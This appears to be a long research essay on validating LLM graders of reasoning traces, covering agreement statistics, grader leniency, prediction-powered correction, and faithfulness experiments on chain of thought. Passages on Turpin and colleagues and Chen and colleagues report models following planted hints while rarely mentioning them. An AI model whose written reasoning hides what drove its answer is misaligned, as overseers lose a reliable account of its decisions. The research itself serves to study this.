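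Automatic grading makes far larger studies possible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether language models notice impossible statistics when weighing conflicting sources, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify the reasoning in 673,000 traces. A person spending a minute on each would need more than five years of full-time work. An automatic grader can also regrade every trace when the rubric changes, whereas one of the neuroradiologists had to score all 60 steps again after the team settled the final rubric.

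People have a different advantage in that they can notice when the scheme or the data is wrong. The idiom annotators found that many answers marked wrong were defensible. An automatic grader that receives the gold label as the correct answer is unlikely to flag an error in it. The *BrainTRACE* grader receives a reference answer but not the radiology report behind it, so it cannot check the reference.

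Models can help find bad gold labels if they aren't shown those labels. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a check in which three models labelled dataset items from scratch. A person then reviewed 500 of the items where the models' verdict differed from the original label, and judged whether the original was correct, wrong or ambiguous. A similar check on MAGPIE and DICE would probably have found many of the faulty labels before anyone graded a trace.

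### Errors that lean one way

In *BrainTRACE*, GPT-4o and two neuroradiologists scored the same 60 steps for quality from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa was 0.82 between the two neuroradiologists, and 0.74 and 0.65 between GPT-4o and each of them. On these figures, GPT-4o is slightly less reliable than a third human reviewer would be.

The grader's labels for critical errors look worse. Both reviewers had flagged every critical error that the grader flagged, but the grader found only 48% of one reviewer's errors and 54% of the other's. These percentages imply that it flagged 15 of the 60 steps, while the reviewers flagged 31 and 28. A study that relied on the grader would report a critical error rate of 25%, when human reviewers would report about 50%. Grading more steps would reduce the random error in the 25% but would not bring it closer to the reviewers' rate.

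Agreement on quality also varied from one stage of the task to the next.

| Stage | Reviewer and reviewer | Reviewer 1 and grader | Reviewer 2 and grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the main abnormality | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Early change between scans | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Character of the change | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Trend in the extent of disease | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Latest status | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
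| Final synthesis | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The sample is small, but low agreement with the grader seems to have different causes in different rows. The two reviewers almost always agreed on the character of the change and the grader differed from both, so the grader was probably wrong. On the final synthesis, the reviewers also disagreed with each other, so the grader had no clear human standard to meet.

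Pradhan and Goley's automatic grader had a looser threshold than a human labeller for one label and nearly the same threshold for another. The labels describe what a trace does with a particular source, and a trace can have several. For the comparison, one of them labelled 100 randomly chosen traces without seeing the grader's labels.

| Label | Traces, grader | Traces, author | Traces, both | Kappa |
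|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the source | 92 | 87 | 87 | 0.74 |
| Questions it | 21 | 24 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Defers to it | 79 | 54 | 52 | 0.39 |
| Discounts it | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Notes a conflict of interest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The grader found deference in 79 traces and the author in 54. In almost all the disagreements, only the grader found deference, so its total is far too high by the author's standard. For questioning, the totals are close (21 and 24), but only 13 traces appear in both counts. The grader's mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel, so it is acceptable for estimating how often models question a source but poor for identifying the traces in which they do.

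Pradhan and Goley argue that the grader is conservative about questioning, so their published rates are probably a lower bound, but a difference of three traces in 100 is too small to establish that the grader is conservative. The comparison also has only one human annotator, who co-wrote the study, and some of the disagreement may come from that person's threshold.

Two automatic graders can also have different thresholds. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to questions about Chinese essayists on a scale from 0 to 3. On average, GPT-4o-mini's scores were 10.5 points out of 100 higher than those of a large Qwen3.5 model, or about 0.3 on the original scale, but the two graders ranked the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A constant difference in leniency doesn't change a rank correlation, so a comparison with human scores should also include the difference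 between the averages.

One person also graded 200 of the answers scored by Qwen (weighted kappa 0.71) and 100 of those scored by GPT-4o-mini (weighted kappa 0.68). The human and automatic grades differed mainly on whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. The rubric gives a 1 for covering about half of the required claims or fewer and a 2 for covering most of them, so a borderline answer could reasonably get either.

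Wu and colleagues consider the split between correct and incorrect answers more robust, with 82% agreement for the Qwen grader. But they count 2 and 3 as correct and 0 and 1 as incorrect, and the annotator and the graders disagreed most over whether an answer was a 1 or a 2. Merging the levels doesn't remove those disagreements, because the two scores end up in different groups. Only one person graded the answers by hand, so it is also unclear whether two people would have agreed any better on the borderline ones.

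### Single traces and model averages

Kuroki and colleagues compared their automatic graders' scores with those of two researchers trained in chemistry, who independently scored 60 traces, six from each model. The table gives rank correlations for two of the facets, calculated across individual traces and across the ten models' average scores.

| Facet | Compared | Expert and expert | Expert 1 and graders | Expert 2 and graders |
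|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | Single traces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Predictive reasoning | Model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Experiment design | Single traces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Experiment design | Model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

On predictive reasoning, the automatic graders agree only moderately with the human labels on single traces but rank the models in nearly the same order, the same pattern that Steen and Markert found with summaries. A developer could use these graders to compare models on prediction, but not to decide whether a particular trace deserves a 1 or a 2.

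The results for experiment design are less clear. The experts agreed better on single traces than on averages. Averaging six traces still leaves some random error, which can easily change the models' order if their scores are close. The 95% interval for the experts' correlation of 0.60 runs from −0.26 to 0.91, so it is a weak standard for judging the graders. Kuroki and colleagues therefore treat the prediction scores as validated in this setting and the design scores as only suggestive.

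The sample also contained few bad traces. Among the traces that neither grader model had written, 21 got a 2 for design from both graders, and each expert's average for those 21 was 1.95. None got a 0 from both graders. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a 0 for design can be trusted, though a developer looking for failures would care most about traces with that score.

The two graders agreed much better with each other. On a separate set of 400 traces, their model averages correlated at 0.98 for design and 0.96 for prediction. These correlations are higher partly because this set has 40 traces per model instead of six. But two graders that follow the same rubric may also reward the same superficial features, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

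A prompting experiment points to this risk. Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine of the models to state contrasting predictions for each mechanism. The average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but accuracy in identifying the mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The models may have just written more of what the rubric rewards. People applying the same rubric might also have given higher scores. If so, the weakness is in the rubric's anchors, and replacing the grader would not fix it.

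### Comparisons when people are uncertain

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a common test of automatic graders can mislead. Many studies conclude that a grader is as good as a person if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In MNLI, one of the paper's datasets, labellers decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging a single inference in a trace. Five people labelled each item, and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled it 20 times. The next table compares Krippendorff's alpha between people with alpha between the human majority label and the model's majority label.

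| Items | Share of items | Between people | People's majority and model's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model's majority label differed from the human one on 11% of the items on which all five people agreed, although the top row suggests that the model is as good as a person. In SNLI, a similar dataset, the figure was 20%. The model seems to do better than people only on the items that divided them. If two people disagree on an item, a third label can't reduce agreement any further, and Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can look good on such items.

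Their comparison is biased in the other direction. The items were selected because everyone agreed on them, so agreement between people has to be 1.00, and the gap of 0.17 in the second row does not measure how much worse the model is than a new human annotator. Measuring that would require a sixth person, who would also sometimes disagree with the other five. The 11% is more useful because those are mostly cases with a clear answer that the model got wrong. The model is old, but the method applies equally well to a current grader.

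Alpha between the model's 20 repeated labels was 0.96. A grader tends to repeat its mistakes, so averaging many runs of the same grader removes very little of its error. Human errors, by contrast, vary from person to person, so a second or third annotator often corrects them.

On the final synthesis stage of the reasoning traces in *BrainTRACE*, the grader's agreement with each reviewer (0.42 and 0.50) was higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other (0.31). This suggests that the stage needs clearer anchors, or more reviewers, before anyone can tell how good the grader is. The higher agreement is not enough to conclude that the grader was the best of the three.

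### Sending uncertain cases to people

A team can also divide the traces between automatic graders and people. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, did this for 3,376 traces from programming tasks. Three models each judged every trace three times as valid or invalid, giving a confidence from 0 to 1 each time. A trace counted as valid if it was internally consistent and progressed coherently towards the solution. A label became final if the judgements for it made up more than 80% of the total confidence of all nine. Otherwise, two people judged the trace independently.

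If all nine judgements have equal confidence, a split of eight to one gives a support of 0.89 and is settled automatically, while seven to two gives 0.78 and goes to people. But if the seven judgements have a confidence of 0.9 and the two dissenting ones 0.5, the support is 6.3 / 7.3 = 0.86, and the split is settled automatically.

The design concentrates human effort on the traces where graders disagree, which is sensible if those are the traces they get wrong. But if all three models overlook the same subtle flaw, they label the trace "valid" with high confidence and no person sees it. The *BrainTRACE* grader missed about half of the critical errors, and a grader that misses an error has no obvious reason to report low confidence. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that subtle errors may have gone undetected.

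Having people also read a random sample of the confident cases is a safeguard that takes little work. If they find no errors in 100 such traces, the true error rate among the confident cases is probably below about 3%. If they find errors, the team can adjust the confidence required or, if it only needs averages, correct for the errors.

### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

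Suppose a grader scores reasoning validity on 5,000 traces and the average is 2.40. People then score a random 300 of these traces. Their average is 2.10, and the grader's average on the same 300 is 2.35. The grader is therefore too generous by 0.25 on the traces that people have read. Because they are a random sample, 0.25 is also the best estimate of its generosity on all 5,000:

corrected average = 2.40 − (2.35 − 2.10) = 2.15

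Rearranging gives 2.10 + (2.40 − 2.35), which is the human average plus an adjustment for which traces happened to be drawn. The grader's scores suggest that the 300 traces were slightly worse than the rest, so the human average of 2.10 is probably a little low.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023 (cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels the corrected estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average over repeated sampling.

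Let *h* be the human score for a trace and *g* the grader's, with *N* traces in total and *n* that people have read. When the *n* traces are a random part of the *N*, the variance of the corrected average is:

variance = Var(*h*) / *N* + Var(*g* − *h*) × (1/*n* − 1/*N*)

The first term is the variance that would remain if people read every trace. The second is the variance added by reading only *n* of them, and it depends on how much the grader's error varies from trace to trace. A grader that always scores exactly 0.25 too high adds no variance, because reading even one trace would be enough to measure its error.

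If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.8, the variance of their difference is 1.0 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.37.

| Estimate | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 5,000 traces | 2.40 | 0.013 | 2.38 to 2.42 |
| People alone, 300 traces | 2.10 | 0.058 | 1.99 to 2.21 |
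| Corrected | 2.15 | 0.037 | 2.08 to 2.22 |

The uncorrected grader gives by far the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 735 hand-labelled traces.

A weak grader can make the estimate worse. If the correlation were 0.4, the variance of the difference would be 1.09 and the standard error 0.060, slightly higher than with the human scores alone. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to a 2024 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, lets the analyst control how much the predictions contribute. Here, the analyst would multiply the adjustment of 0.05 by a weight. The best weight is the correlation times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the grader's, which is 0.89 for the stronger grader and 0.44 for the weaker one. A grader whose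 scores are uncorrelated with the human scores gets a weight of 0, which leaves the human average unchanged.

Pradhan and Goley's 100 double-labelled traces show how much the answer depends on the label. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the difference between the grader's and the person's labels is the share of traces on which they disagree, minus the square of the difference between their overall rates. The table uses a weight of 1, and all figures are in percentage points.

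| Label | Correction to the grader's rate | Standard error, corrected | Standard error, human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the source | −5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Questions it | +3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Defers to it | −25 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

For endorsement, adding the 673,000 automatic labels makes the 100 human labels as informative as about 240 human labels. For questioning and deference, the team would have learned about as much about the overall rate from the 100 human labels alone.

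The correction takes the human scores as its target. If annotators give low reasoning scores to every trace with a wrong answer, or share a halo effect, the corrected average will include the same bias. The correction also treats ordinal scores as numbers, which a team can avoid by correcting the share of traces at or above each level instead. The variance formula assumes that traces are independent, so several traces about the same sentence need a calculation that accounts for the grouping.

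A correction estimated from human labels also requires the grader, its prompt and the kind of trace to stay the same. Kuroki and colleagues point out that their human labels cover only traces written under the original prompt, so they don't directly validate the scores for traces written under the more explicit instructions. A correction estimated from the original traces could be wrong for the others.

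Most importantly, the 300 traces have to be a random sample. People's labels for the traces that a grader was unsure about, as in Yin and colleagues' design, can't simply go into the formula. Suppose the grader is confident about 4,000 of the traces, where it averages 2.55 and is too generous by 0.15. It is unsure about the other 1,000, where it averages 1.80 and is too generous by 0.65. A team that read only unsure cases would subtract 0.65 from everything and get 1.75. Correcting each group separately and weighting by size gives the right answer:

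0.8 × (2.55 − 0.15) + 0.2 × (1.80 − 0.65) = 2.15

This requires a random sample from each group, including the confident one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most work of this kind assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, but that newer methods let a team choose what to label next as results come in.

Comparing models by automatic grades requires a separate correction for each model, because a grader may score some models more leniently than others. *BrainTRACE* regraded 52 answers from GPT-5.4 and found a pass rate of 32.7% with GPT-4o as the grader, but 15.4% with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The graders differed less on answers from Claude and Gemini models. GPT-4o may favour a model from its own developer, but these answers have no human labels, so the other two graders could equally be too strict.

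Correcting each model's average separately takes many human labels. If the 5,000 traces come equally from five models, the 300 readings give only 60 per model. With the standard deviations and correlation above, each corrected average has a standard error of about 0.08, so two models would have to differ by about 0.23 for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The gap between the idiom study's 1.5B model and its larger ones is probably bigger than that, but telling the three larger models apart might take several hundred human readings of each.

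## Experiments on whether the labels describe what the model does

A model may understand the idiom even when its trace scores 0 for understanding, and a lack of understanding may not be why it got the answer wrong. To test either possibility, researchers have to change what the model knows or what the trace contains and see whether the answers change.

### Supplying the definition

Phelps and colleagues ran one such test after their hand grading. The 1.5B and 7B models had often failed to define the idioms. If missing knowledge was limiting their performance, a definition in the prompt should help them more than the 14B model, which already defined most idioms accurately. The team had the 32B model define every expression in DICE and in FLUTE, another of the study's four datasets, and appended each definition to the original prompt. For example, it defined "off the hook" as being free from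 a responsibility, obligation or troublesome situation.

FLUTE's task differs from DICE's. The model receives a sentence containing an idiom and a second sentence containing a correct or incorrect paraphrase, and classifies the two sentences as agreeing or contradicting each other. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | FLUTE, original prompt | FLUTE, with definition | DICE, original prompt | DICE, with definition |
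|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.577 | 0.663 | 0.499 | 0.487 |
| 7B | 0.812 | 0.864 | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| 14B | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.863 | 0.842 |

Only the two gains on FLUTE were statistically significant. Phelps and colleagues explain the difference between the datasets by noting that DICE requires attention to the surrounding sentence, and a definition does not help with that.

This result partly supports grading understanding and reasoning separately. The definition helped the models with poor understanding scores when the task depended on meaning, but it didn't help when the task depended on context. A single grade for trace quality would not have predicted that pattern.

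But there are other explanations. On FLUTE, a definition nearly gives away the answer. If the second sentence says that the inspector freed Marcus from an obligation, a model can match "freed" and "obligation" to the words of the definition. The gain shows that the definition helped, but not that the model lacked the knowledge before. The 14B model also had little room to improve on 0.929.

The original Qwen2.5 models' scores are a bigger problem for the diagnosis. Without a definition or a trace, the 1.5B version scored 0.849 on FLUTE and the 7B version 0.921. The definition therefore recovered only about a third of what the 1.5B model had lost through its later training, and about half for the 7B model. Perhaps that training damaged the models' knowledge of idioms, or perhaps they kept the knowledge but stopped using it when they wrote traces, and the definition only prompted them to use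 it again. An annotator couldn't tell which had happened, because the traces would contain the same bad definitions in both cases.

The lack of improvement on DICE is hard to interpret because the two small models were guessing. If a model can neither define the idiom nor use the context, giving it the definition may not raise its score, because it still cannot use the context. The same result would occur if the models ignored the definition.

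A stronger version of the experiment would add two control prompts, one with a false definition and one with the definition of an unrelated idiom. These would show whether the content of the definition matters or whether any extra line changes the model's behaviour. The team could also check whether a correct definition helps most on the sentences where annotators had marked the original definition as missing or inaccurate, as it should if the labels describe what the model lacks.

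### Definitions in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a larger scale. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects other than English. The model reads a sentence or short dialogue containing an idiom and chooses the idiom's meaning from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. In a second condition, the prompt also gives the figurative meaning in English.

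The table shows accuracy on figurative uses in the 12 languages and dialects with the least training data, for six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Without the meaning | With the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 43.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 35.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 (4B) | 27.1% | 31.7% |

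The large gains for Llama and Mixtral suggest that these models often didn't know the idiom. Almheiri and colleagues call the second condition a test of reasoning, but the models are still asked what the phrase means, and the prompt now contains the answer. With the meaning supplied, accuracy was about the same for single sentences and dialogues, so the models may hardly have used the context.

Some models still failed when given the idiom's meaning. DeepSeek-R1 (70B), the largest model from the idiom study, chose the right meaning in Chinese, Japanese and Russian 55.1% of the time without help and 54.3% of the time with the meaning in the prompt. Ignorance of the idioms can't explain the errors that remain. The model may have struggled to match an English definition to options in another language, or with the format of the test. If a definition doesn't help, that is therefore weak evidence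 that the model already understood the idiom.

The researchers supplied meanings only for figurative uses, so the correct option was always the one that the prompt described. Literal uses would be a more interesting test because the definition could mislead the model. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 96% of figurative uses but only 51% of literal ones, and when given an idiom with no context, it chose the figurative meaning far more often. Giving such a model the idiomatic meaning of "off the hook" could make it more likely to misread the literal sentence about Grandad's telephone. Half of DICE is literal, so this could have cancelled out a benefit on the idiomatic half. Phelps and colleagues don't report the two halves separately.

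### Valid traces and faithful traces

Both experiments change the prompt, so they don't show whether the model uses the trace. A trace can be valid without being faithful. For example, a model might answer "literal" because the word "phone" usually goes with literal uses of "off the hook", and write a careful, valid argument about the receiver that has no influence on the answer. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as when a model relies on the mistaken rule that idioms never go with times of day and writes that rule down.

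Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to measure both properties, but argue that validity better supports claims about reasoning ability, because checking the steps distinguishes a model that reliably builds correct steps from one that uses a shortcut. Their idea of validity is broader than the reasoning facet in the idiom study. It requires every step to be correct by the rules of the subject, so a false definition would also make a trace invalid.

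One objection to grading traces is that a valid trace may play no part in producing the answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens, and treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, not as a condition that traces must meet before they are graded. They propose measuring it as the share of deliberate changes to a trace that alter the final answer as expected. But for the highest of their three levels of evidence, they require only a test of validity and recommend a test of faithfulness as an extra.

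Whether a valid written argument is enough evidence depends on the claim. A model that regularly writes valid arguments about unfamiliar sentences has shown some ability to reason about idioms, even if it settled on its answers in some other way, just as a student who copies an answer and then proves it correctly has shown an ability to write proofs. The evidence is weaker if the model had already settled on the answer, because defending a known conclusion is usually easier than finding it. With only two possible answers, a model may be able to write a plausible argument for either. A valid argument that the model didn't use to reach its answer also doesn't help a developer find out why it got a particular sentence wrong.

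The modern version of the objection goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), that paper found that models rationalise biased answers without acknowledging the bias. Later experiments put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, also cited by Jia and Mu, reasoning models that followed the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

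An annotator who grades such a trace can judge the stated argument correctly and still miss what led the model to its answer. The idiom study had no planted hints, but something the model didn't mention, such as how often people use a phrase figuratively, could still have influenced its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite one reply to this research, that leaving out a cause doesn't make a trace useless. A hint can influence which arguments the model writes, and those arguments can then influence the answer.

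### Judged and measured importance of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a step reveals how much the step matters. They measure a step's importance by its advantage:

advantage = P(answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(answer | trace before the step)

To estimate each probability, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached a target answer. The main analysis used the trace's own final answer as the target, whether right or wrong, and a second analysis used the correct answer.

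In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks about a possible error in its work. The first asked whether the error was in the problem setup, and the chance of reaching the model's final answer didn't change. After the second, which asked whether the error was in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

The team collected 1,800 traces from each of three small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, with the longer thinking mode off. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Estimates from 50 continuations are too noisy to detect such a change between two neighbouring steps, so the team looked for lasting jumps and pooled the estimates before and after each jump. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

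The team then tested whether other language models could identify these steps, given the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and the step to be rated. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the estimates. Models that the team trained for the task did better, as the next table shows for the 0.5% of steps the models rated most important.

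| Final answer of the trace | Steps that were consequential | Highest rate the noise would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | About 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | About 72% |

Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a right answer. They also give a more mundane explanation, which is that the consequential step in a trace with a wrong answer is often the one that states the answer, and that step is easy to find. The contrast between right and wrong answers disappeared when they measured importance by the chance of a correct answer. The trained models did worse overall with that measure, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones.

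The readers in this study were language models, so it doesn't show how well people would do. Annotators grading validity also aren't trying to predict advantage, and the two can differ. Du and colleagues describe a logic problem in which one step evaluates part of the expression. If the model gets that part right every time, the step has no advantage, even though a wrong value there could have made the answer wrong. A definition of "off the hook" would also have no advantage if the model always recalled it correctly.

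For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions seems too strong. With thinking mode on, the share of traces with a better-than-even chance of a correct answer at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts writing. But each of the 50 continuations contains a full line of reasoning, so a better-than-even chance at the start shows only that the model succeeds more often than not when it reasons in writing.

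The study is better evidence against inferring from a trace what caused the answer. An annotator may correctly mark a definition as false but wrongly conclude that it decided the answer. Du and colleagues also tested the effect of a hint, using 100 online anecdotes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong. When the prompt included an expert's contrary view, the model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of traces with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one printed example, the trace discusses the author's intentions, a friend's advice and the harm done at some length, while the probability of the final answer stays near 100%. An annotator could grade all of these considerations without learning much about why the model gave that answer.

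Traces that help a model also may not be the ones people find clear. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* trained models on four kinds of trace and asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the best performance, but the interpretability ratings didn't match the performance ranking. All five models in the idiom study learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so an annotator who marks down a confusing trace may be penalising a style that helps the model.

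### Changing a step and watching the answer

Jia and Mu planted errors in traces that had led to correct answers. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. Across 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, the results varied greatly with the difficulty of the test.

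| Test | Normal accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The GSM8K errors were changes to numbers or operations, while the others were misleading statements, so the team also tested numerical errors on a harder arithmetic task, where they spread in 64.5% of cases. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. But misleading statements spread in only about a fifth of cases on that same task, so the kind of error also seems to matter a good deal.

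They describe traces on easy tasks as decorative because the model reaches the right answer whatever the trace contains. This doesn't quite follow, because the model keeps writing after the planted error and may work out the correct value again from the question. Those new steps could be essential even though the model ignored the false one. The experiment does show that a single false step often doesn't determine the answer, which is a good reason not to assume that a false definition caused an error. The idiom study's 7B model was also in this experiment, and it followed planted errors less than the other models did.

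Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's internal state instead of its text. Each question is a chain of two to six lookups among made-up names, and the model writes down the name it finds at each step. The researchers did a second run where the lookup gave a different name, recorded the internal activity at that name, and copied it into the original run. They then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the different name implies.

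With Qwen3-4B, it did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activity to a random position. Editing the written name had the expected effect in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. But part of the gap may come from the method, because even when they used it to change the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time.

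The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps, and the rate at which it did so fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern, with models following the trace more on harder tasks. An important difference between the tasks is that a model can often recalculate a number in a school mathematics problem but has no prior knowledge of made-up names. There is no general rate of faithfulness to apply to idiom traces.

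A step's position in the trace may also matter. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces off at different points and estimates the model's confidence in its answer at each. Steps that come after the model commits to an answer have little effect on that answer. A long, careful check near the end of a trace could therefore earn a good grade for reasoning even if it had little effect on the answer.

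*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for showing that the written trace produces the answer. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, extra computation without that step's content should not give the same benefit, and the model should not settle on its answer internally before the trace reaches it. None of the experiments above meets all three conditions.

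A practical first experiment would be to edit the definitions in idiom traces. A researcher could take a trace about Marcus and the inspector that correctly defines "off the hook", change the definition to "furious", delete everything after it and have the model continue 50 times. If the share of "idiomatic" answers falls from, say, 95% to 40%, the model is using the definition. The telephone sentence would not work for this test because "literal" is the right answer under either definition, so an unchanged answer would not show whether the model used the definition.

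The experiment would also need a harmless edit for comparison, such as rewording the correct definition, because any interruption might change some answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes a control of this kind and tests every trace, not only those with a correct answer. Testing every trace is particularly important for idioms, because Phelps and colleagues used the wrong answers to diagnose what each model lacked. If models ignore their definitions only when they answer wrongly, a test limited to right answers would not detect it.
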